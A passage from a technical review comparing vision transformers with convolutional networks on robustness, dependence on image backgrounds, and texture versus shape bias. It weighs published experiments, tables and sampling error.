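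The shorter recipe lowered DeiT-S's ImageNet accuracy by 3.1 points, but DeiT-S still won the tests of distribution shift, so this handicap can't explain its win. DeiT-S also leads in the check with 300 passes, which removes the handicap. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) repeats the comparison with the 300-pass DeiT recipe for every model, and DeiT-S is again much more robust than ResNet-50. Changing ResNet's filters to depth-wise ones, which each process a single channel, made it about as accurate as DeiT-S on ordinary images, but it was still significantly less robust.

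A better objection is that ResNet-50 may have been at a disadvantage in the longer runs. Wightman and colleagues looked for the best way to train an unaltered ResNet-50. They report accuracies from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4% with their own longest recipe, which takes 600 passes. The DeiT recipe gives 78.4%, and their own 300-pass recipe gives 79.8%. DeiT-S has almost exactly the same accuracy after 300 passes, so a ResNet-50 trained this way would have matched it in both size and accuracy. It is less clear whether it would also have matched DeiT-S in robustness, because Hesse and colleagues found that long recipes of this kind reduced robustness.

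Wightman and colleagues describe the general problem with a formula:

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

An equal-recipe study keeps the training recipe fixed and changes the architecture. But the best recipe for one architecture need not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can unintentionally favour one side. For example, a recipe with 600 passes over the training data worked better than one with 300 for ResNet-50, but worse for ViT-B. The differences were more drastic in the adversarial experiments of Bai and colleagues. DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of ordinary accuracy and 8.4 points of robustness when they trained it with a convolutional recipe, and training collapsed when they used AdamW for ResNet-50.

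An ideal comparison would use the best training recipe for each architecture. Wightman and colleagues consider this unrealistic because nobody has the time and computing power to search every recipe. Pinto and colleagues approximate it by using strong published checkpoints. Their approximation depends on how much work other people have put into each architecture, and a better recipe for ViT-B/16, DeiT3, appeared soon afterwards.

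Bai and colleagues test whether changing the architecture changes robustness when the training stays the same. This is the right test for someone who wants to know what the architecture contributes, but the result holds only for the training recipes they tried. It is more convincing because DeiT-S led under several of them. Pinto and colleagues test which of the available networks behaves best, which is what someone choosing a network needs to know. They can't establish why a network behaves well, because the architecture and recipe change together.

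A year earlier, the same three researchers had taken a middle position in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2021). They found that convolutional networks were competitive in some relevant cases when they were pretrained and fine-tuned similarly to transformers. They recommended studying how training and architecture interact, rather than looking for an intrinsic advantage of transformers. That seems right, because an architecture's effect may depend on the training recipe, in which case no single comparison can measure it.

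### Matched pairs and averages

Vishniakov and colleagues compared individual networks that were closely matched, even in computation, with 17.5 GFLOPs for the supervised ViT and 15.4 for the supervised ConvNeXt. Any difference in calibration between these two is therefore unlikely to come from accuracy or size. But a single pair may not be representative. ViT has a slightly higher shape bias than ConvNeXt in their base-size CLIP pair, while ConvNeXt leads by almost 10 points in the largest CLIP pair they tested. Close matches are also harder to find at other sizes. The largest supervised ViT and ConvNeXt are within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy, but the ViT needs almost three times as many operations.

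Matching models by size and matching them by accuracy can give quite different results. In the 300-pass experiments of Bai and colleagues, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50, which is about the same size, by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A. It leads ResNet-101, which is about as accurate but has twice as many parameters, by only 1.6 points. Bai and colleagues consider matching by accuracy fairer, because a more accurate network should do better on harder images too. Someone with a fixed amount of memory might reasonably prefer matching by size.

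Averaging over many networks partly cancels out the peculiarities of individual checkpoints, so one badly trained ViT matters little. But it doesn't remove systematic differences between the two groups. If transformers generally have newer training recipes, an average over forty of them still includes that advantage.

When Hesse and colleagues compare ways of training, they reduce this problem by using nearly the same architectures on both sides. They can't do that when they compare architectures. Their selection of models also differs between comparisons, so an average from one shouldn't be compared with an average from another.

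### What a comparison has to report

Readers can only tell what a difference between the families means if a study reports at least the following:

- the exact checkpoints, with their pretraining data and training recipes
- the image size in fine-tuning and testing, and how the test images were resized and cropped
- the ImageNet accuracy, parameter count and number of operations of every network
- whether the families shared a recipe, and how much effort went into tuning it for each
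- how many distinct networks each average covers, and how much the results vary between training runs and through sampling error in the test set

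## Do transformers depend more on the background

A network can be good at using the background without depending on it. If it still labels a photograph "cow" when someone covers the cow and leaves only the meadow, it can use the background. If it no longer labels the photograph "cow" when someone keeps the cow but replaces the meadow with a street, it depended on the meadow.

One network can do well on both tests, inferring a cow from a meadow when only the background is visible and recognising a cow on a street. So transformers could use backgrounds better than convolutional networks and still depend on them less. Dependence causes more trouble in practice, because a network that needs the usual background may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

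### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

The usual test of need is ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2021) built for *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and musical instrument. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The test set has 450 images for each class, or 4,050 in all. Three versions of it matter here:

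- the original photographs
- "mixed-same", in which each object has a background from another photograph of its own class
- "mixed-random", in which the background comes from a randomly chosen class

The background gap is the accuracy on mixed-same minus the accuracy on mixed-random. Both versions have visible edges from cutting and pasting, which can confuse a network whatever the background shows, and the subtraction roughly cancels their effect. Comparing mixed-random with the original photographs would be less informative because the originals lack these edges.

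A network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes can be tested without further training. Its answer counts as right if the predicted class belongs to the correct group out of the nine, so mistaking one breed of dog for another is not an error. This makes the task much easier than ordinary ImageNet classification.

Pinto and colleagues tested their 13 checkpoints this way. The table gives nine of them.

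| Model | Original (%) | Mixed-same (%) | Mixed-random (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 94.57 | 83.21 | 76.20 | 7.00 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 94.32 | 81.19 | 76.67 | 4.52 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.95 | 93.95 | 90.42 | 3.53 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 98.20 | 95.19 | 91.63 | 3.56 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 98.49 | 95.23 | 92.30 | 2.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.36 | 92.35 | 88.00 | 4.34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.02 | 94.05 | 90.05 | 4.00 |
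| Swin-B | 97.75 | 90.94 | 86.47 | 4.47 |
| Swin-L | 98.02 | 92.99 | 88.47 | 4.52 |

The percentages for ViT-B/16 correspond to 3,740 correct answers out of 4,050 on mixed-same and 3,564 on mixed-random. Changing the class of the background reduces its correct answers by 176, or about 4.3% of the test set. ConvNeXt-B drops by 143, from 3,805 to 3,662.

If the figures are taken at face value, the transformers depend on the background more than ConvNeXt does and less than the smallest ResNet. Results for the larger ResNets are mixed. BiT-R101x3 is level with Swin-L, but the largest BiT has a gap of 5.8 points. Pinto and colleagues also prepared the images in a way that put BiT at a disadvantage, so its figures are less reliable than the others.

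Paul and Chen found that their ViT lost more accuracy than BiT when the background was replaced with one from another class. Pinto and colleagues found that both ViTs lost less than every BiT. Which design loses less evidently depends on the checkpoints or the details of the test.

### How much a difference of 0.8 points means

ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B differ by 0.8 points, which is 33 images out of 4,050. Another sample of 4,050 images would give somewhat different gaps, and the standard error measures how large such chance variation typically is. A simple estimate treats the four accuracies involved as if they came from separate sets of images:

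standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / 4,050]

Here p₁ to p₄ are 0.9235, 0.8800, 0.9395 and 0.9042. The standard error is 0.0089, or 0.9 points, slightly more than the difference itself. The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.6 points, so on this estimate ConvNeXt-B might even depend more on the background.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the four accuracies come from the same objects. An object that is hard to recognise tends to be hard for both networks and on both backgrounds, and subtracting the accuracies cancels this shared difficulty. If a background from another class never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the errors it causes in one network are unrelated to those it causes in the other, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points. The 95% interval still just includes zero. The standard error would fall further if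 the background caused both networks to fail on largely the same images, but checking this requires their answers to each image.

So this pair alone is weak evidence that ViT depends on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The comparison with the smallest ResNet is more reliable. BiT-R50x1's gap is 2.7 points larger than ViT-B/16's, and the pessimistic estimate of the standard error is 1.1 points. Sampling error probably doesn't explain that difference, although how the images were prepared might explain some of it.

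The other models add some evidence that ConvNeXt depends less on the background. All three ConvNeXt sizes have smaller gaps than all four transformers, which would happen one time in 35 if the seven gaps were in random order. But the seven networks are much less than seven independent pieces of evidence. They were all tested on the same 4,050 objects, and the three ConvNeXts share a design, a pretraining dataset and a training recipe, so a peculiarity of the recipe would lower all three of their gaps together.

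Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. ConvNeXt-B is 7.5 points more accurate than this ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to depend less on the background. Hesse and colleagues confirm the pattern over 326 networks, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between accuracy and independence from the background (1 would mean that both measures rank the networks identically). Part of ConvNeXt-B's advantage may therefore come from being the better classifier, whatever the reason for its higher accuracy.

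ViT-L/16 is a closer match to ConvNeXt-B in ImageNet accuracy, at 84.3% compared with 85.5%. ViT-L/16 has a gap of 4.0 points, so the difference between the two models' gaps shrinks to 0.5 points, or 19 images.

Another way to compare the networks is to count mistakes instead of correct answers. ViT-B/16 makes 310 mistakes on mixed-same and 486 on mixed-random, an increase of 57%. ConvNeXt-B goes from 245 to 388, an increase of 58%, so by this measure the two are about equally affected. BiT-R50x1's mistakes increase by only 42%, but this is hardly a reason to prefer it, because it makes about twice as many to begin with. Differences in accuracy between networks affect both measures, so it is better to compare networks of equal accuracy.

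### Covering the object or the background

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, measured both how much networks use the background and how much they need it in the same experiment. They had been generating images that excite particular features inside a network, starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step until the chosen feature responded as strongly as possible. The images had better backgrounds when the network was a transformer.

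Some features of ViT-B/16 respond only to backgrounds. One in the sixth layer seems to detect grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, it responds to the ground but not to any patch that contains the wolf. Convolutional networks also have background features, so the existence of such features doesn't distinguish the two families. It also doesn't show how much the final label depends on them.

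To measure dependence on the background, Ghiasi and colleagues used the bounding boxes that come with many ImageNet photographs, which are rectangles people have drawn around objects. They masked either everything inside the boxes of the correct class, which removes the object, or everything outside them, which removes most of the background. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest scores.

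In the table, the last two columns give the accuracy as a percentage of the same network's accuracy on whole images.

| Network | Whole image (%) | Object only (% of whole-image accuracy) | Background only (% of whole-image accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 28.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 31.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
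| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 17.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 15.9 |

With only the background visible, ViT-B/16 keeps 32% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 19%. With only the object visible, ViT-B/16 loses 4% and ResNet-50 loses 10%. All four transformers keep more of their accuracy than any of the four convolutional networks in both conditions, so in this test transformers use the background better and also need it less. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, shows the same split. From the background alone, the transformers keep 15% to 19% of their top-1 accuracy and the convolutional networks keep 8% to 10%.

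Ghiasi and colleagues point out a weakness in the evidence that transformers need the background less. The "object only" images keep everything inside a bounding box, so a picture of a wolf still shows some of the grass and snow at its feet. Transformers may do well on these images partly because they make better use of the background that remains. The "background only" images have less of this problem, since removing the box usually removes the whole object.

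Masking also creates a large blank area, which ordinary photographs don't have, so a network might lose accuracy because the blank area is unfamiliar rather than because the background is missing. ImageNet-9 avoids this by filling the space with another real background. Ghiasi and colleagues describe their results as showing that transformers have an advantage whenever information is missing, from either the object or the background. That fits the table better than a conclusion about backgrounds in particular.

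The results are also harder to interpret because the images come from the ImageNet training set. The networks had been trained on these photographs, or others from the same collection, with their labels, which is why whole-image accuracy is so high. A network that has learned the training photographs more thoroughly may recognise a particular meadow without having learned a general association between cows and meadows. Repeating the test on validation images would remove this doubt.

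Finally, the experiment tested only older convolutional networks, not ConvNeXt. The ViT-B/16 is 84.2% accurate on the ImageNet validation images, while a ResNet-50 with the original training recipe is about 76% accurate. The experiment is good evidence that these ViTs handle incomplete images better than older convolutional networks, but it doesn't show how they compare with ConvNeXt.

### Object focus in a larger collection

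Hesse and colleagues also use ImageNet-9 but turn the scale around, so that a higher number is better. They call the result object focus:

object focus = 1 − (accuracy on mixed-same − accuracy on mixed-random)

The accuracies are fractions, so a background gap of 7 percentage points gives an object focus of 0.93. In their comparison of the two families, transformers average 0.93 and convolutional networks 0.92. The transformers' average background gap is therefore about one point smaller, whereas in the earlier study ViT-B/16 had a larger gap than ConvNeXt-B.

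The difference narrowly passes the paper's strictest significance threshold, p < 0.05. Object focus has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the collection, after leaving out the best and worst tenth of the models, so a difference of 0.01 between two groups of 46 is about 2.4 standard errors. If repeated entries left only 23 distinct convolutional networks, the difference would be just under 2 standard errors and no longer clearly significant. Both averages are rounded to two decimals, so the unrounded difference could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

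The results for individual networks help explain why the two studies disagree. All the networks in the next table were trained only on ImageNet-1k, with ordinary class labels. RegNet is a family of convolutional networks from 2020. DeiT-T and DeiT-B are the tiny and base sizes of DeiT.

| Network | Family | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-400MF | convolutional | 4 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
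| DeiT-T | transformer | 6 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 29 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 28 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 88 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 87 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

ConvNeXt-B again depends less on the background than ViT-B/16 and Swin-B do, so this part of the earlier result holds with different checkpoints, although the test images are the same and this isn't a fully independent confirmation. Other networks in the group pull the convolutional average down, including several RegNets that score between 0.86 and 0.91. Based on the average, a convolutional network picked from this group will probably depend on the background a little more than a transformer of the same size, but that doesn't mean ConvNeXt will.

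Transformers have the clearest lead among the smallest networks. DeiT-T is slightly less accurate than RegNetY-400MF on ImageNet, but its background gap is about 10 points, compared with 14 for RegNetY-400MF. Accuracy can't explain this difference, and it is too large to be sampling error. Network size might contribute, since DeiT-T has 6 million weights and RegNetY-400MF has 4 million. But RegNetY-800MF, which also has 6 million, only reaches 0.89.

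At the base size, the training recipe seems to matter about as much as the model family. DeiT-B has the same architecture and training photographs as ViT-B/16 but a different recipe, which was enough to close the gap with ConvNeXt-B. DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-B both have an object focus of 0.95, to two decimals.

Other changes to training had mixed effects on object focus. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised its average from 0.93 to 0.95 for convolutional networks and from 0.94 to 0.95 for transformers, but neither increase was significant. Training for 600 passes with the recipe of Wightman and colleagues left it at 0.92. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72 but lowered object focus from 0.94 to 0.93, so a network can learn to rely much more on shape without relying less on the background.

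Self-supervised pretraining had the largest effect, but whether it raised or lowered object focus depended on how the network was then trained. Hesse and colleagues found that object focus was lower than in supervised networks (0.88 against 0.93) when only the last layer was trained on the ImageNet classes, and higher (0.95 against 0.93) when the whole network was fine-tuned. The lower score surprised them because earlier work had shown that self-attention in self-supervised transformers concentrates on the outlines of objects, which suggests that they ignore the background. They conclude that attention maps may not reliably explain a network's decisions. Pinto and colleagues had used such maps in their test with digits and small photographs, but the accuracies in that test also supported the conclusion they drew from the maps.

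One pair in this group looks like strong evidence for transformers, but its ResNet should be checked before the comparison is given much weight. The models are ResNet-50, with 26 million weights, and ViT-S/16, with 23 million. Both were pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO, and then only a last layer was trained for the ImageNet classes. Their ImageNet accuracies are 75% and 77%, but object focus is 0.69 for the ResNet and 0.91 for the ViT. The ResNet keeps only 3% of its accuracy on corrupted images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 51%, so there may be a problem with the checkpoint or with how the images were prepared for it. When the whole network is fine-tuned, DINO's ResNet-50 reaches an object focus of 0.92.

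How the test images were prepared may also explain why BiT scores differently in the two studies. Hesse and colleagues report a gap of about 9 points for the smallest BiT, while Pinto and colleagues report about 7, although both used a version pretrained on ImageNet-21k. That discrepancy is about twice the average difference between the families.

### Noise and misleading landscapes

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) measured how much networks depend on the background. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with the exact outline of each object. Leaving the objects in place, they added random noise to either the object or the background and compared the resulting accuracies. A network that relies mainly on the object should lose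 more accuracy when the noise is on the object.

They also corrected for differences in accuracy, which the background gap doesn't account for. They divided the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average accuracy. Without this step, a network that almost always succeeds or almost always fails would seem unaffected by where the noise is.

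As the noise grew stronger, the transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, while the ResNets did not. This suggests that transformers can shift towards the object when an image becomes harder to read, which fits the masking experiment's evidence that they use the background flexibly. But few photographs have heavy noise, and the comparison was again with ResNets, so it isn't evidence about ConvNeXt.

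RIVAL10's exact outlines also separate the object from its surroundings better than bounding boxes do, leaving no strip of grass around the wolf's feet. But when the noise covers only one side of the outline, the outline stays visible, so some information about the object's shape can remain even when its interior is unreadable.

Waterbirds instead tests whether a network learns to rely on a misleading background during training. Its images show birds pasted onto landscapes, and the network must label each bird a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a network can classify 95% of these images correctly from the background alone.

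The test measures accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and landscape. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, usually for a combination in which the bird and landscape don't match. A network that labelled every image by its landscape would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, however well it did on average.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal and Li (2023) compared ViTs with convolutional networks on Waterbirds and two other datasets. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in general, like the one between water backgrounds and waterbirds. They found that ViTs pretrained on a large enough dataset were more robust to these correlations than convolutional networks. They attribute this to the ViTs' ability to learn more from the few training images in which the correlation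 fails.

Because the result depends on pretraining, it is not an advantage of the transformer design by itself, and someone with a small dataset and no pretrained checkpoint shouldn't expect it. Worst-group accuracy also reflects the fine-tuning on biased images, whereas ImageNet-9 tests a classifier that is already trained. A network could have a small background gap after ImageNet training and still learn to rely on water when nearly every waterbird in its new training set appears on water.

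Overall, transformers did better in these tests than older convolutional networks, both at using backgrounds and at doing without them. The results don't support the claim that transformers generally depend on the background more than convolutional networks do. The only sign of greater dependence is in the comparison with ConvNeXt, where the difference is small, shrinks when the models' accuracies are closer, and disappears with the DeiT recipe.

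### What would settle it

A better test would need more objects than the 4,050 in ImageNet-9. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points at the usual 5% threshold would require about 38,000 objects under the pessimistic estimate of sampling error and about 9,000 under the favourable one. Placing each object on many different backgrounds would also help, because a single random background may be unusually confusing or unusually plain. It would not replace additional objects, since an object that is hard to recognise in itself would remain hard on every background.

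The comparison would also need a ConvNeXt and a ViT of similar size and accuracy, trained on the same images. To avoid favouring either network, researchers should train both with at least two recipes, such as those of DeiT and ConvNeXt, and repeat each run with several random seeds. If ConvNeXt had the smaller gap under both recipes, its design would be a likely cause. If the order changed with the recipe, as the scores of ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B suggest it might, there would be no general answer to which family depends more on the background. Publishing each network's prediction for every image would let others calculate the sampling error exactly instead of estimating it from the averages.

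## Which networks decide by texture and which by shape

A network that doesn't use the background can recognise a cat by its outline (shape) or its fur (texture). Most claims about which of these vision transformers and convolutional networks rely on more are based on images that Geirhos and colleagues made, such as one of a cat with elephant skin.

### The cue-conflict test

The set has 1,280 cue-conflict images from 16 everyday classes, such as cat, elephant, boat, chair and clock. Each image combines two photographs through neural style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step until its features in a trained network match the first photograph in layout and the second in overall statistics. For example, a cat keeps its outline but has an elephant's grey, wrinkled skin instead of fur.

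An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, so experimenters first combine its scores for all kinds of cat, all kinds of boat and so on. The answer is then the class of the shape, the class of the texture, or one of the other 14. There are two common ways to turn these answers into a score:

shape accuracy = shape answers / all images

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

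Shape accuracy is therefore shape bias multiplied by the share of images on which the network names either cue. If two networks differ in that share, the two measures can rank them in opposite orders. Here is an invented example with 100 images:

| Invented network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
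| B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 75 |

Network B has a higher shape bias than Network A even though it predicts the shape's class less often. This is only because it so rarely predicts the texture's class. In most of the images, its prediction matches neither the shape nor the texture.

Pinto et al. report shape accuracy, while Vishniakov et al. and Hesse et al. report shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle et al., 2025) uses a version of shape bias that corrects for how often the network recognises the shape.

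The number of images also differs. Doshi and colleagues list 1,200, while the percentages that Pinto and colleagues give correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,280. Sixteen shapes and sixteen textures make 256 pairings, so 1,280 images would be five of each. In 80 of those images the shape and texture would come from the same class and so would not conflict, and removing them leaves 1,200. If Pinto and colleagues included those 80, a network that decided purely by texture could still score about 6% for shape.

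### Early results for transformers

ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture in 70% to 80% of cases, according to Doshi and colleagues, while people choose the shape in about 95%. Researchers gave transformers the same test soon after they appeared. Naseer and colleagues reported less texture bias in transformers, and so did Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers More Like Human Vision?* (2021). Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues also found that the transformers' mistakes were more like human ones.

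Those results probably hold for the networks tested. Hesse and colleagues report a shape bias of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.40 for ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet-1k alone. But ResNet-50 is an old network, so here too it may not represent recent convolutional networks. In Hesse and colleagues' collection, shape bias rises strongly with ImageNet accuracy among convolutional networks but only weakly among transformers. Comparing transformers with an old convolutional network will therefore tend to show a larger gap than comparing them with a recent one.

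### Results for recent networks

Pinto and colleagues found the following shape accuracies. The numbers of images follow from the percentages.

| Network | Images answered by shape | Shape accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT (range of six networks) | 398–476 | 31.1–37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 392 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 394 | 30.8 |
| Swin-B | 345 | 27.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 450 | 35.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 604 | 47.2 |
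| Swin-L | 385 | 30.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 473 | 37.0 |

ViT-L/16 is far ahead of the other networks. At the base size, ViT and ConvNeXt differ by only two images. Swin is behind ConvNeXt at both sizes, by 3.7 and 5.1 points. Those gaps are about 2 and 2.7 standard errors if the images are independent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

All six BiT models name the shape more often than ViT-B/16 and both Swins, and slightly more often than ConvNeXt-B. This is surprising because BiT models are ResNets, the networks that gave convolution its reputation for relying on texture.

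Pinto and colleagues conclude that Swin relies on texture more heavily than ConvNeXt. That is plausible, but shape accuracy doesn't establish it, because it doesn't show how many of Swin-B's answers on the 935 images where it missed the shape named the texture and how many named an unrelated class. The shape biases that Hesse and colleagues report also give some reason for doubt. Base-size versions of SwinV2 and ConvNeXtV2, the successors of the two designs, score 0.41 and 0.40. Both learned from ImageNet-21k, though ConvNeXtV2 also had self-supervised pretraining. With adversarial training, the original Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B both score 0.73. Swin's greater reliance on texture may therefore be a property of the particular checkpoints, or partly of the measure.

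The tie between ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B also depends on the checkpoint, because this is the weak ViT-B/16 discussed earlier. The DeiT3 version that Vishniakov and colleagues used has a clear lead in shape bias. Their appendix adds other sizes:

| Training and size | ConvNeXt shape bias (%) | ViT shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, base | 33.3 | 39.8 |
| Supervised, large | 39.8 | 51.3 |
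| Supervised, huge | 41.3 | 57.1 |
| CLIP, base | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| CLIP, large | 56.9 | 53.9 |
| CLIP, huge | 67.0 | 58.5 |

Under ordinary supervised training, ViT has a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt at every size, and its lead grows from 3.4 points to 15.8. Under CLIP training, ViT leads by only half a point at the base size, and ConvNeXt leads in both larger pairs. So two kinds of transformer, Swin and the larger CLIP versions of ViT, seem to lean more on texture than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The CLIP result uses the better measure for this purpose, because shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

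Either model size or training data could explain why shape bias rises so much between the base and large CLIP models. The base models learned from LAION-400M and the larger ones from LAION-2B, which is about five times as big. Vishniakov and colleagues cite a ViT with 22 billion weights that reaches 87% shape bias, near the human level.

Even the networks with the higher shape bias have trouble with unusual textures. Vishniakov and colleagues compared the four base-size models on ordinary ImageNet photographs that people had annotated with possible sources of difficulty, such as pose, darkness or an object in the way. For each difficulty, they divided a model's error rate on the photographs with that difficulty by its overall error rate. The ratio was highest for unusual texture in all four models.

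Across many networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant difference in average shape bias between transformers (0.32) and convolutional networks (0.29). Changes in training had much larger effects. Vision-language models such as CLIP averaged 0.56, while the same kinds of network trained with class labels averaged 0.35.

### Three objections to cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues doubt that the test measures texture bias in either family of networks. Their first objection is that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. One image with the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs contains recognisable parts of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to the shape of a chair leg.

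Another objection is that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. In an image of an aeroplane made of clocks, the sky contains clocks too. A network that combines evidence from all positions will therefore find far more evidence for the clock, even if it has no special preference for texture.

Their third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have encouraged them to look for a matching silhouette in the picture.

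Doshi and colleagues provide evidence for the objection about the background. They tested 86 networks on a version of the images in which the texture fills only the object. The object's shape is the same, so a measure of shape recognition should hardly change, but shape bias rose substantially across the networks. The increase was about as large as the one ordinary networks gain from training on stylised images, a method Geirhos and colleagues introduced to make networks rely on shape.

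The silhouettes affect only the comparison with people. The other two problems affect both families, since every network is tested on the same images, so they don't explain a gap between ViT and ConvNeXt. But they make the gap harder to interpret, because ConvNeXt may rely more on texture, or it may respond more to small outlines or to whatever appears most often in the picture.

A more basic problem with forcing a network to choose between two cues is that it may follow the more conspicuous one and still be able to do without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore distinguish preference from reliance, and measure reliance by removing a cue.

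### Removing one cue at a time

They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 classes, and chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with high confidence. They then made four altered versions of each:

- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur but keeps most edges.
- To destroy the overall shape, they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces.
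- To destroy local shape as well, they used the six-by-six shuffle described earlier, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people also took the test. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from written class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for each network and for the participants.

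| | Texture smoothed (%) | Overall shape destroyed (%) | Local shape destroyed (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 91.0 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 92.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 90.6 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 94.1 |
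| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

With texture smoothed away, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin perform almost equally. Combined with their original accuracies, the percentages correspond to about 685, 680 and 685 correct answers out of 800. So this test gives no sign that ConvNeXt needs texture more than transformers do, or that Swin needs it more than ConvNeXt. Switching the training recipe changes ResNet-50's result by 7 points, several times the differences among those three.

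Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The gap between the basic ResNet-50's 80% with texture reduced and 28% with shape disrupted is weaker support for this than it looks, because the second alteration is more severe. By the paper's measurements, shuffling a six-by-six grid leaves only 18% of the shape, while a bilateral filter with almost the same settings as the one tested leaves about 52% of the texture. ResNet-50 might lose much more accuracy if a filter removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removes shape. Stronger blurring doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes much of the shape.

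The shuffled images are better evidence on their own. Every piece keeps its texture, so a network that recognised cats by fur alone should do nearly as well on them as on the intact images. The basic ResNet-50 loses 72% of its accuracy, which is hard to explain if it mostly matches textures.

The same reasoning makes the transformers' good results in that column hard to interpret. DeiT may keep 73% of its accuracy because it depends less on any single cue, or because it is better at classifying an animal from small pieces of fur and colour. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and a high score on shuffled images is not a sign that a network recognises the whole object by its shape. The result is consistent with the masking experiment of Ghiasi and colleagues, in which transformers coped better with incomplete images.

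Differences within each family are large. ViT, DeiT and the CLIP ViT have the same number of weights, yet they keep 64%, 73% and 76% of their accuracy when local shape is gone. Among convolutional networks, EfficientNet keeps 24%, EfficientNetV2 42% and ConvMixer 44%. Burgert and colleagues infer from such cases that better training alone doesn't guarantee less dependence on local shape, and that architecture or capacity may matter too. (The unequal model sizes mentioned earlier also affect the comparison with ConvNeXt.)

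The type of picture also affects reliance on texture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same basic procedure on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images. Smoothing the texture reduced performance only a little on the photographs but a lot on the satellite images, where fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns. The medical networks depended most on colour. The texture bias of a network trained on ImageNet is therefore partly due to the pictures in ImageNet.

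Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Shape, texture and colour overlap, so no alteration removes exactly one of them, and none removes its target completely. Shuffling creates new block edges and filtering creates unnatural smoothness, either of which can lower a network's accuracy by itself. Modern augmentation also resembles the shuffling, as mentioned earlier. The brief exposures and short list of classes may not reflect how people normally see.

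### Visual anagrams

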